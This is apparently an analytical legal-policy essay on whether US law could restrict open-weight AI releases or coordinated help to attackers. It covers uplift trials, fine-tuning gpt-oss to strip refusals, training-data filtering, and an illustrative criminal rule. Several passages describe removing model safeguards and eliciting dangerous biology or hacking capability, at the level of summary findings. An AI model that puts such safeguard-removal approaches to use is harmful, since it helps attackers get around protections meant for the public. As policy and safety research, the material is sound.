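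O'Toole did not rule on the First Amendment. FIRE's *Judge Lifts Gag Order on MIT ‘Subway Hackers’* explains that he didn't need to, because the MBTA was unlikely to win under the hacking law. Speakers can therefore cite the decision against attempts to extend that law to speech, but it leaves open whether Congress could ban such a talk with a clearer law. Much the same would apply to a talk about ways to bypass an AI model's safeguards.

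The students obeyed the order and missed the conference, so their court victory came too late for them to give the talk. They had no plans to give it elsewhere but still wanted to publish their research, according to a court filing on Justia's *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson et al* (2008). Ten days was long enough to stop a one-time event, but the order was much less effective at keeping the research secret, because the conference had already given out copies of the slides and the MBTA had put the students' confidential report in the public court file. At the hearing, a lawyer acknowledged that the ticket system was "compromised", the Associated Press reported.

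### What AI developers now withhold

When AI companies release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Most of their omissions about biology and hacking are voluntary.

In an April 2026 technical report, Anthropic said that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. The company described a few that the software's maintainers had already fixed, and withheld the others because more than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired. For some of the withheld flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a withheld document about the flaw. When Anthropic releases the document, anyone can repeat the calculation to check that the company has not changed it.

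Under a custom called coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a software flaw tells the maintainer first, waits for a repair, often for about 90 days, and then publishes. The custom is older than language models and usually rests on professional habit or contracts, not a legal duty of secrecy. It depends on private help to an identified recipient, which a carelessly written rule against coordinated assistance would discourage.

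The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the same model that month. It reported that Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts. It warned that the simulation had no active defenders, so the result did not prove that the model could break into a well-protected network. The institute disclosed the type of task and the success rate, but not a working script for the attack. It gets early access to models through agreements with developers, and no American law controlled what it said.

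Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card includes test results and expert judgements about biological weapons but no working protocols. SecureBio and other researchers made a similar choice with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory problems that they introduced in 2025. They described the test and published scores but did not release the questions publicly, so critics need their permission to check whether the questions measure anything dangerous.

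Nuclear weapons are the main exception to this voluntary practice, because the Atomic Energy Act requires secrecy by restricting weapon design information. No comparable statute makes a biological method or a software flaw secret as soon as someone discovers it. Anthropic has relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, to test its models for nuclear risks, and its system cards have reported only broad conclusions.

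California's SB 53 now requires the largest AI developers to publish safety information. It permits them to remove details that would endanger the public but does not require them to. A company can therefore remove too much for commercial reasons and present this as a safety measure, and readers will have trouble telling the difference.

### Who can use the details

The benefit of disclosing a detail depends on whether anyone can act on it. A software maintainer needs to know the exact flaw to repair it, while the public has little use for that information until the repair is ready. Publishing the details afterwards still helps criminals attack machines that have not been updated, but it also lets other programmers look for the same mistake in their own work.

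Biology has no equivalent of a software update. The bird flu board's majority and minority disagreed partly because a list of mutations is useful only to laboratories that can look for them in wild viruses and respond. In a country that lacks the equipment or the vaccine, publication does little more than warn health officials. The argument for publishing a usable biological method is therefore weaker than the argument for publishing a repaired software flaw, unless the method helps people prepare before someone misuses it.

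Independent checkers have a stronger claim to the details than the public does. A developer may want its model to look powerful to customers and safe to regulators, and it can use the same score to support either claim if it doesn't explain how it got the score. Checkers need enough detail to repeat the work, as they could with Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5 and weaker models. For a test of dangerous capabilities, they may need the full questions and the model's answers.

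Enemark proposes a compromise for biology that would also suit AI. He would let governments license the export of a complete paper to named scientists when the case for open publication was in doubt. Fouchier had estimated that perhaps 1,000 experts could have used his results. A paper shared that widely may leak. If each of 1,000 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. Enemark accepts that some recipients would pass the findings on, but argues that this would still spread them less than publication in *Science*.

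Limited sharing works best when a small number of people can fix the problem. If an outside researcher finds a way to draw hacking skills out of a hosted model, she can tell the developer, wait for it to change its filters, and then publish. With an open-weight model, nobody can repair every copy, so the method may never be safe to publish. She would have to decide whether the warning would help defenders more than the method would help attackers, and in most cases American law would leave that decision to her.

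## Can a law measure uplift?

A statute can define uplift exactly, but nobody can yet measure it well enough to settle a close case. Uplift is how much a release increases a person's chance of achieving a harmful result. If a release raises that chance from 2% to 5%, the uplift is three percentage points.

Researchers often report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead, which would be 2.5 here. Ratios can mislead legislators because they don't show how much risk a release adds. A law against releases that "double the risk" would ban one that raises the risk from one in a million to five in a million but allow one that raises it from 30% to 50%.

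### Choosing the baseline

The same file can have a large uplift or none, depending on the baseline p₀. In an invented example, a novice has a 1% chance of success with internet search, 3% with the open models already online, and 4% with a new open model. The new model's uplift is three percentage points over search but one point over existing open models. If a closed model also gives the novice a 4% chance, the uplift over that model is zero.

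The most useful baseline for a release decision is whatever a person could use if the developer kept the weights private. That includes every open model already online, but closed models only to the extent that their safeguards let dangerous requests through.

The 2024 Commerce Department report that BIS cited when it exempted open weights used a similar comparison. In it, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration examined "marginal risk", meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and existing technology. The approach is still useful, but the report's evidence is older than all the trials and models discussed below.

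A law that limited only marginal risk could let a large total risk build up in small steps. If ten successive releases each raise the chance of serious harm by one percentage point, every release looks minor, but together they raise it by ten points. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, warns about this and recommends considering absolute risk too. But an absolute limit could block a model when equally dangerous ones are already online, which would protect nobody.

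### One client or a thousand readers

In an invented example, a consultant gives one group tailored help with an attack, and a developer separately publishes a model that 1,000 would-be attackers download. The consultant could provide more uplift per person even if the model leads to more total harm.

| | Attempts | Chance without help | Chance with help | Added expected successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
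| Coordinated help | 1 group | 1% | 20% | 0.19 |
| Publication | 1,000 people | 1% | 1.4% | 4 |

The consultant gives the group 19 percentage points of uplift, which adds 0.19 expected successes. The publisher gives each reader only 0.4 percentage points, but with 1,000 readers that adds 4 expected successes, about 21 times as many. An expected success is an average, so 0.19 means that similar help to 100 such groups would produce about 19 extra successes.

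This result depends largely on the number of attackers. Publication adds more than the consultant does only if at least 48 people use the model to attempt an attack. With ten attackers, it adds just 0.04.

The 1% baseline matters as much. It implies that about ten of the 1,000 people would succeed without publication. That might be realistic for online fraud, but it is far too high for attacks that kill thousands, which are very rare. If each reader's chance instead rose by the same ratio from 0.01% to 0.014%, publication would add only 0.04 expected successes. The example also treats every success as equally harmful and leaves out any defenders who use the published model to stop attacks.

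A rule based on coordination would punish the consultant but not the publisher, even on the original figures. Coordination is therefore a reasonable guide to how much help each recipient gets, but a poor guide to total harm. Supporters of the proposed line must rely on their other arguments, about blame and the effect on other people's speech. If legislators also want to limit total harm, they need a separate rule for exceptional releases, based on evidence about how many people would try to cause harm.

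### What the trials found

The best direct evidence on uplift comes from a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitated the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

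The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The measured uplift was therefore −1.4 percentage points, but nine successes are too few to show whether the models helped or hindered. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

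Other measures were more favourable to the models. Participants who had them got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a model made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The plausible range was again wide, from 0.74 to 2.62.

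Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

Models from the same period made a much bigger difference to work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who worked without AI. The study was small, with groups of 10 and 47 people,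 and participants knew whether they had a model. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards, which suggests that the baseline should at least partly include closed models.

A law against "substantial uplift" would therefore have to specify the tasks on which uplift is measured. A court would find a large effect if it looked only at written problems, but no clear effect if it looked at finished laboratory work. Even a very high test score may be a poor guide to what people can do in a laboratory. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Most participants in the laboratory trial failed even though they could use o3.

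One explanation is that laboratory work depends on hands-on skills. But *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, found that bad advice also played a part. It examined one task that began with a choice participants could make entirely on a computer. Of the 60 people with AI models who requested materials, only 29 used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. The original coding had counted 56 of the 60 as requesting the right materials.

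Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found. The trial is therefore weaker evidence that current models are safe, but this improvement doesn't show how much uplift those models give. The 29 people who chose correctly may have been better at laboratory work, so the others might not have matched their 41% success rate even with the right advice. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a similar laboratory trial of 2026 models.

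Evidence about experienced people is also incomplete. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, biologists with doctorates planned a hypothetical attack better with AI models than with the internet alone, though none of their plans was fully workable. There seems to be no public trial of whether models help such people in a laboratory, even though they start much closer to success than novices do.

Someone who succeeds at laboratory tasks is also still a long way from causing a disaster. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked about the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. When the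 forecasters imagined a new trial in which models raised success at the core tasks from 5% to 25%, the median rose to 0.7%. These are opinions about an event with few precedents, but they illustrate how a fivefold uplift in the laboratory could mean much less than a fivefold increase in the risk of disaster.

### Retraining a model to find its limits

Trials with ordinary users can't show what a determined attacker might get from an open model after retraining it. OpenAI tried to find out before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues retrained copies of the larger model to stop refusing dangerous requests and to perform as well as possible at biology or hacking. They assumed the attacker was skilled and had at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but not enough skill or computing power to build such a model from scratch.

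The retrained model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model, at both biology and hacking, but slightly better at biology than the best open models of the time. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained copies did not reach "High" capability. In biology, OpenAI rates a model "High" if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

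Testing a retrained copy of an open model is better than testing only the released version. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained copy beat the expert baseline. A regulator who tested only the released version would have missed this capability.

The comparison with other open models is less reliable, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models. It therefore probably overstates how dangerous gpt-oss was relative to them. But the researchers had limited training data and may have missed abilities that a better-equipped attacker could bring out. OpenAI also chose the tests and the threshold for a product it wanted to release. Since no human novices took part, the tests compared models' scores and did not measure p₁ or p₀ directly.

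Developers may also be able to lower p₁ before release by leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about such threats but performed as well as the others on unrelated subjects. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, whereas attackers could undo earlier protections within a few hundred steps.

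The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's total, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

OpenAI tried a milder approach with gpt-oss, roughly halving some of the biology material in its training data, but this made little difference to the model's biology scores. Partial filtering may therefore reassure a regulator without reducing uplift much.

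### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models are far behind closed ones, a new open release can't give attackers the newest abilities, though it can still give them more than they had. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both measured this gap.

According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short hacking tasks as the best closed models released four months earlier. On a longer simulated attack, it was nearly seven months behind. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months between open and closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put the overall gap, not just in hacking, at four to eight months.

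The measured gap between models depends on who chooses the tests. DeepSeek's own results for its V4 Pro model implied that it was about two months behind leading American models. CAISI tested it in April 2026 on a wider set of tasks, including some that were not public, and put the gap at about eight months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it had committed to its tests before seeing the results.

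The two bodies then tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on an undefended network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The assessment used only a small set of tests.

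These gaps don't measure uplift, because no human attackers took part. They could also make an open release look less important than it is. In the joint assessment, the testers turned off the safeguards around the American models, which an ordinary attacker can't do. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. A weaker open model may be more useful to someone who can't get past a closed model's filters.

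A cheap model can also increase total harm without making any single attempt more likely to succeed, because it lets more people try, or lets one person try many times. AISI estimated that a long run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, but only $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far.

### What should trigger a legal duty?

A law needs a trigger, a test that determines which models it covers. The main candidates are training compute (the number of calculations used in training), capability tests and expert judgement.

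Training compute is the easiest measure to administer. Developers keep records of it and can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply. The repealed export entry 4E091 used a compute threshold. But compute is a poor guide to uplift. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of text, so a compute threshold would have covered both or neither, despite their very different knowledge of biological threats.

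Capability tests are closer to what legislators care about, but with a legal threshold, a small difference in score could decide whether a model is legal. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their results were uncertain by several percentage points, so the same model could fall below the threshold on one run and above it on the next. Testers can reduce this problem by repeating the test and requiring a clear margin above the threshold. They also need to test retrained copies, choose the tests in advance, and replace those that leak into training data.

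Experts can consider evidence that no single score captures, such as whether attackers could get the necessary materials, but they can also be badly wrong. Before the results of the laboratory trial were known, the median virologist in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted that 40% of the participants with AI models would complete the core tasks. The actual figure was 5.2%. The superforecasters did better, with a median of 16%, but they also predicted an uplift that the trial didn't find. After the forecasters saw the results and each other's predictions, their estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together. An expert panel would therefore be more useful if it worked from test results and published its reasons, which would also give a judge something to review.

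The triggers would work better in sequence than alone. A compute threshold, plus a category for the small specialised models it would miss, could determine which developers have to test. The test results could identify the few models that need closer study. Only a finding of serious uplift over what is already available would then justify delaying or blocking a release. Requiring a developer to run tests burdens speech much less than a ban does.

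### What a court would want proved

Under strict scrutiny, the government would need to show more than a correlation, as in the violent video games case. To prove this convincingly for model weights, it would have to compare the release with models already online and show that a better test score lets real people do more.

No public study of an open-weight model tests both the model itself and people using it. Hong and colleagues tested people using closed models, while OpenAI tested an open model without human participants. The government could combine the two kinds of evidence, and a court might accept the combination because nobody can ethically run a trial of real attacks. It would help if independent testers had retrained the new model and its existing open rivals in the same way.

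Time would be a problem even with unlimited money. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared six months later. Two of the companies released new models during the trial. If a licensing law gave officials 30 days to approve a release or go to court, they could not wait for a trial like this, so judges would mostly have to rely on quicker tests and expert predictions.

A developer would also propose less restrictive measures, such as filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* would support that argument. The government could answer that the filtered models still used dangerous information when someone supplied it, and that dangerous hacking skills are harder to filter out because they overlap heavily with ordinary programming.

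Uncertain evidence would usually favour the developer under strict scrutiny, because the government has the burden of proof. The combined analysis of the laboratory trial found an 85.5% probability that the models helped at least a little with a typical task. That would be enough for a court that asked only whether some uplift was more likely than not, but not for one that required proof of a large uplift, because the same analysis could not rule out that the models had no effect.

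A court that deferred to the government on national security, as the Supreme Court did in *Holder*, would require less evidence. It might accept test scores from retrained copies of the model and a sworn statement from officials about which groups were looking for such a model.

Deference would not help the government much if its own tests contradicted its case. If it tried to block an American model that was no better at hacking than Kimi K3, the developer could use the joint assessment to argue that attackers already had an equally capable model. A restriction that was justified when it began could also lose its justification later. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to eight months, someone abroad may publish a comparable model before the lawsuit ends. A statute could address this by making each restriction expire after a few months unless the government proved again,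 against a new baseline, that the release would add to the danger.

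## Where would the line fall in practice?

A workable version of the proposed line would punish people who knowingly help a particular recipient prepare a grave crime, while other laws would govern open publication. It would give clear answers in most ordinary cases, but would be much less clear about a developer who publishes after a specific warning or a consultant who only suspects a client. The most useful recent decision for drafting such a rule concerns a private lesson in making bombs.

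### One man's manuals and one man's lesson

A man named Arthur ran Tackleberry Solutions, a company that sold manuals and videos on wartime tactics and improvised explosives. The FBI began investigating him after a fatal incident in June 2020 involving a customer, Joshua Blessed. In Blessed's home, agents found six of Arthur's manuals and 14 live pipe bombs identical to ones the manuals described.

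The FBI then sent an informant known as "Buckshot", who paid for private training. He said that federal agents had been to his house and that he wanted to be ready when they returned. Arthur spent three hours teaching him to defend the house, partly with explosives. Prosecutors charged Arthur under the known-recipient offence in section 842(p). The conviction stood even though the charge was based on knowing what Buckshot intended, and Buckshot was only pretending.

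In December 2025, the Fourth Circuit upheld the statute 2–1 in *United States v. Arthur*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fourth Circuit (2-1) Upholds Ban on Teaching Any Person How to Make* (2025) quotes both opinions. The majority compared the lesson to handing over the explosives and held that such teaching is mostly speech integral to criminal conduct. The teacher does not have to share the student's purpose, as long as he knows what it is.

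The majority also said that the teacher must know of the recipient's plan when he gives out the information, so an author who only later learns of a reader's plan has not committed this offence. It added that the offence seems to require information directed to specified people, "rather than just sent out into the ether". The judges thought the separate intent offence was a more natural fit for broad publication, but said they did not need to decide.

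Arthur's lawyer said he would ask the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Upholds 25-Year Sentence For Bomb Instruction*.

*Arthur* shows both the appeal and the weakness of the proposed line. Arthur sold manuals to the public and also taught one man in private. The lesson was easier to prosecute because he knew who was listening and what the listener said he wanted to do. But the lesson harmed nobody, while at least one buyer of the manuals seems to have built bombs from them.

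### An illustrative rule

The following rule is an illustration, not existing law. It combines two elements, the connection with a recipient that mattered in *Holder* and the knowledge that section 842(p) requires.

1. It is a crime to give an identified recipient model weights, usable instructions, or technical help with running a model, retraining it or removing its safeguards.
2. The giver must act by arrangement with the recipient or send the help directly to them. Posting something publicly counts only if the giver posts it in order to deliver it to that recipient.
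3. The giver must know at the time that the recipient intends to use the help for a listed crime. The list covers attacks with explosives or with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and computer attacks likely to kill people.
4. People "know" the recipient's intention if they are aware of it, or if they believe it is highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it.
5. The rule does not cover summary findings. It also does not cover good-faith work to test, repair or defend a system with people whom the giver reasonably believes to be doing the same.

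The first part names weights and safeguards because it is unclear whether section 842(p) covers them. The third adds lethal computer attacks, which section 842(p) leaves out. It doesn't mention designated terrorist groups because the material support law already makes it a crime to help them, even with peaceful work.

The second part goes slightly further than the proposed line because it also covers unsolicited help. An engineer who emails a retrained model to a known bomber unasked is as blameworthy as one who sends it at the bomber's request.

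The definition of knowledge comes from a patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), in which the Supreme Court held that deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge only if a person believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Carelessness is not enough. This definition addresses Judge Roger Gregory's warning, in his *Arthur* dissent, that juries may infer knowledge from a failure to investigate suspicious circumstances.

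Most people the research exemption protects would be innocent even without it, because they know of no criminal plan. Its main purpose is to let a judge dismiss a weak case early. It also covers safety testers who play attackers and ask colleagues for help in that role.

The rule would leave existing crimes in place, including the intent offence in section 842(p).

### Eight cases

The table applies the illustrative rule and existing federal law to an American developer, researcher or company. "Settled" means current law gives a fairly clear answer, "arguable" means each side has a serious argument, and "unknown" means there is little authority either way.

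| Case | Illustrative rule | Existing law | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory posts weights openly | Lawful | Settled: lawful | No federal law appears to forbid it, although Congress might be able to |
| It posts them after a warning about a particular group | Lawful unless it posts them for the group | Arguable | *Arthur* suggests that public posting is outside the known-recipient offence but does not decide |
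| It tunes a model for a client it knows seeks a weapon | Crime | Settled: crime | The laboratory directs weapons help to someone whose plan it knows |
| A researcher publishes summary results | Lawful | Settled: lawful | A score teaches nobody how to cause harm; nuclear weapon data are a rare exception |
| A researcher publishes a usable method | Lawful | Arguable | Criminal intent would make publishing a weapons method a crime, and a jury might infer it if the method has few other uses |
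| A consultant privately helps a suspect client remove safeguards | Crime only if the consultant knows the plan or deliberately avoids knowing | Unknown | No court appears to have decided how the law treats this kind of help |
| A platform hosts a copy | Lawful unless it hosts the copy for a known attacker | Settled before a specific warning: lawful; unknown afterwards | General awareness of misuse is not participation in a crime |
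| A developer gives weights to vetted researchers | Lawful | Settled at home: lawful; arguable abroad | Nobody plans a crime, but the transfer may need an export licence |

The opinions in *Arthur* differ on a release made after a warning. Gregory imagined a professor who receives a letter from someone planning to attend the professor's lecture on combustion and use the information for violence. He thought prosecutors could conceivably charge the professor for going ahead. On the majority's reading, the professor would probably not be liable if the lecture was meant for everyone, because it was not directed to the letter-writer.

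The illustrative rule follows the majority, because otherwise anyone could stop a release by sending a threatening email. That result is harder to defend if the warning comes from an intelligence agency with good evidence that a capable group is waiting for this particular model. A responsible laboratory would delay the release. If Congress wants to compel a delay, it needs a separate power with the safeguards in *Freedman*, because a criminal trial would come too late to prevent the release.

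The consultant's case depends on the details. Removing safeguards has lawful uses, because filters can block defensive work along with attacks. A client who wants privacy and pays promptly gives the consultant no reason to believe a crime is likely. If the client starts to name a target and the consultant tells him to say no more, the consultant is deliberately avoiding the truth. Many real clients would fall between these two examples.

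Volokh's test would cover the consultant sooner, because the speaker only has to know that the few listeners are *likely* to commit a crime. A lower threshold is easier to defend for a private service than for publication, because refusing one client removes nothing from public debate. But consultants would have to question customers about their motives, and might turn away foreigners or amateurs who had done nothing wrong. Congress could apply the lower threshold only to assistance with biological weapons, where one mistake could kill the most people.

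The platform's position changes if it learns about a particular file. According to notes of a discussion at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, Volokh said that an archive that gathers web pages automatically is not liable until it knows what it has. Expecting to collect something illegal eventually doesn't count as knowledge. If someone proves to the platform that one model is built for a chemical attack, the platform knows about the file but may still not know of anyone who plans to use it.

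Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over users' posts, but not from federal criminal charges. A prosecutor could argue that a platform intends the result if it keeps such a file online after a warning. The platform could answer that it was still investigating, or that it had kept the file for people building defences. The illustrative rule would leave this dispute to existing law.

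A developer would not be guilty if a researcher it had vetted later turned out to be malicious, because guilt requires knowledge at the time of the transfer. The developer's position would change if it learned of the plan and then sent that researcher an update.

### Would the line stop enough harm?

Supporters of restriction object most to the illustrative rule because it would punish only people who help an attacker privately, not people who publish. By the uplift arithmetic, giving a little help to 1,000 would-be attackers can do more harm than giving a lot of help to one.

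Zvi Mowshowitz, who considers open-weight frontier models unsafe, argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone post any open model, whatever the government decides about it, and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. If open models are always exempt, he argues, the only thing the law lets a developer do with a dangerous model is release it openly, which is the most dangerous option.

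Mowshowitz's argument is sound against a permanent exemption for every open release. Supporters of the line can answer that they don't need such an exemption, only a separate rule that requires stronger evidence before restricting open publication, because a restriction takes the model away from everyone. The industry letter that Microsoft hosts similarly calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard suits a hosted model, but the first demonstrated harm from open weights could be a disaster, so pre-release tests would have to count as evidence too.

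A helper could also retrain a model for a client, post it on a public website and claim to have published it for everyone. Under the illustrative rule, the post would still count as help if the helper made it to deliver the model to that client. Prosecutors could look for payments, messages, and features that suit one plan but make little sense for anyone else.

Prosecutors would have more trouble with a helper who never contacts the attackers. Suppose a group complains on a public forum that an open model cannot do some task, and a sympathiser quietly posts a version that can. Nobody arranged this, and the sympathiser may not know who the group's members are. The intent offence might apply if the file contains information about a listed weapon, but would not apply to a hacking model. Congress could extend the offence to lethal computer attacks, but prosecutors would still have to prove the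 sympathiser's purpose, which is hard when he has left no messages.

A wider ban on dangerous files would avoid that difficulty, which supporters of restriction can fairly count as an advantage, but it would do so by also covering people who post such files for innocent reasons. Whether that is worth it depends on how many such people there are, and the number differs greatly between a tool for one attack and a general-purpose model.

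### Would it silence too many people?

The courts have left "coordination" vague, and critics of restriction worry that it has no clear meaning in open-source software. The person who maintains a shared project might work with a stranger for a year without learning their nationality or plans.

The knowledge requirement in the illustrative rule resolves most of this objection. A maintainer commits no crime by working with a stranger, however closely, unless the maintainer knows that the stranger plans a listed attack. One maintainer's knowledge would not make the other contributors guilty.

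If a user announces such a plan, the maintainer should stop helping that user. Fixing a bug that affects everyone would still count as publication, while adding a feature that only the attacker requested could count as help. Some fixes would be hard to classify, and a volunteer without a lawyer might close the whole discussion to be safe. That would hurt the project, but much less than losing the right to publish it.

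Gregory gives the best argument that people will censor themselves. He wrote that speakers can always know whether they have the intention that a crime requires of them, but when the crime depends on the listener's intention, a careful speaker who is unsure about the audience will stay silent. His examples include a publisher who has been warned about one possible reader of a manual on using explosives safely in construction.

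The *Arthur* majority replied that the known-recipient offence had existed for 26 years and that this was apparently one of the first prosecutions under it. If knowledge were as easy to prove as Gregory feared, there should have been more. The small number of prosecutions is reasonable evidence that prosecutors have not abused the offence. It is weak evidence about self-censorship, because court records don't show when a researcher decides not to answer an email.

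Security researchers have had reason to worry about broader laws. Volokh describes how prosecutors charged a man named McDanel under the federal hacking law for revealing a security flaw. In 2003, the government asked an appeals court to reverse his conviction, conceding that it had not shown he meant to help anyone break into a system. In 2002, Hewlett-Packard threatened a security firm, SnoSoft, with liability for publishing details of a software bug, then withdrew the threat.

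The illustrative rule would not apply to McDanel or SnoSoft unless they had posted the information for a known attacker, but it could still discourage private conversation. A researcher who publishes a method may get questions from strangers, some with no university address and no obvious reason for asking. The rule would allow her to answer, but her employer's lawyers might tell her not to. She could post the answer publicly instead, but if the detail is dangerous, that would be less safe than replying privately to an honest student.

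The June order against Anthropic and the secret framework for reviewing new models strengthen the objection about official discretion. CEPA's *AI Confusion* points out that allied countries cannot rule out the administration changing the framework's criteria at its discretion. An official who disliked a company could punish it with an investigation, even if no charge followed.

Critics also suspect the motives of companies that ask for rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks and others think scrutiny of open weights could become regulatory capture, in which rules meant to improve safety protect the largest companies from competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* quotes Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, whose criticism is milder. He thinks many of the warnings are sincere, but notes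 that the companies giving them are vulnerable to cheaper rivals.

Supporters of restriction can answer that a commercial motive doesn't make a warning false, and that the companies opposing restrictions have commercial motives too. A criminal rule also leaves officials less freedom than a licensing system, since prosecutors must convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt and no agency can change the rule by moving a threshold. These points don't fully answer the objection, because investigators with a search warrant can keep a small company's computers for months, and its customers may leave long before a trial. Requiring a senior Justice Department official to approve any investigation of a publisher would reduce this risk, but only if that official is independent of the people making the complaint.

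### Would foreign weights make the rule pointless?

Critics can cite a lot of evidence that American limits on publication would achieve little on their own. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that the Chinese company Zhipu released the open model GLM-5.2 on 13 June, one day after the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, and Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026) cites independent measures that place it within one generation of American frontier models. Chinese models accounted for 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, and American models for 36.5%, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

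According to an article on Just Security, shutting down American open-weight development probably could not slow China. That is a persuasive argument against a broad American ban, because an attacker can download a Chinese model instead.

The objection is much weaker against a rule on coordinated assistance. Weights published by a Chinese laboratory do not come with an engineer to adapt them to an attacker's plan. As capable weights become easier to get, an attack's success may depend more on private expertise. Foreign consultants could still offer that expertise, but attackers would have to find one they trusted. American prosecutors can reach more of the consultants who work in the United States than of those who work abroad.

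Supporters of wider restriction also have a proposal for publication. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would require any model, wherever it comes from, to pass tests for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks before it can enter the American market. This would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to make their models safer, and it would treat American and Chinese companies equally.

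Restricting market access would do little to stop criminals, however. In his statement for Anthropic, Dario Amodei makes this point about banning Chinese models, arguing that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Criminals could also still download a model that failed a test from a foreign server. Amodei therefore says that testing has to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too.

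Without such an agreement, an American limit on publication mainly delays public access to dangerous capabilities. Mozilla estimated in September that open models trailed leading closed American ones by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware. Four months could be long enough to repair many software flaws, so a short delay might be worthwhile for a model that is unusually good at hacking. The same delay would help much less against a biological threat if a vaccine took years to develop.

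### Other ways to handle open publication

Drawing the line at coordination still allows a separate policy on independent publication. The main options for that policy differ in who has to act and whether they act before or after release.

| Option | What happens to an open release | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate rule for functional files | The law bans files built for a listed attack, whoever posts them | General-purpose weights do not reveal one purpose |
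| Staged access | Vetted people receive the weights before the public does | Somebody must choose who gets them |
| Liability after harm | The developer may publish but pays if severe harm follows | A disaster could cost more than the developer owns |
| Regulation of use | The law controls hosts, users and suppliers of dangerous materials | Private copies have no host |
| Safe harbour for tested releases | The developer receives legal protection if the model passes tests | A bad test would protect a dangerous release |

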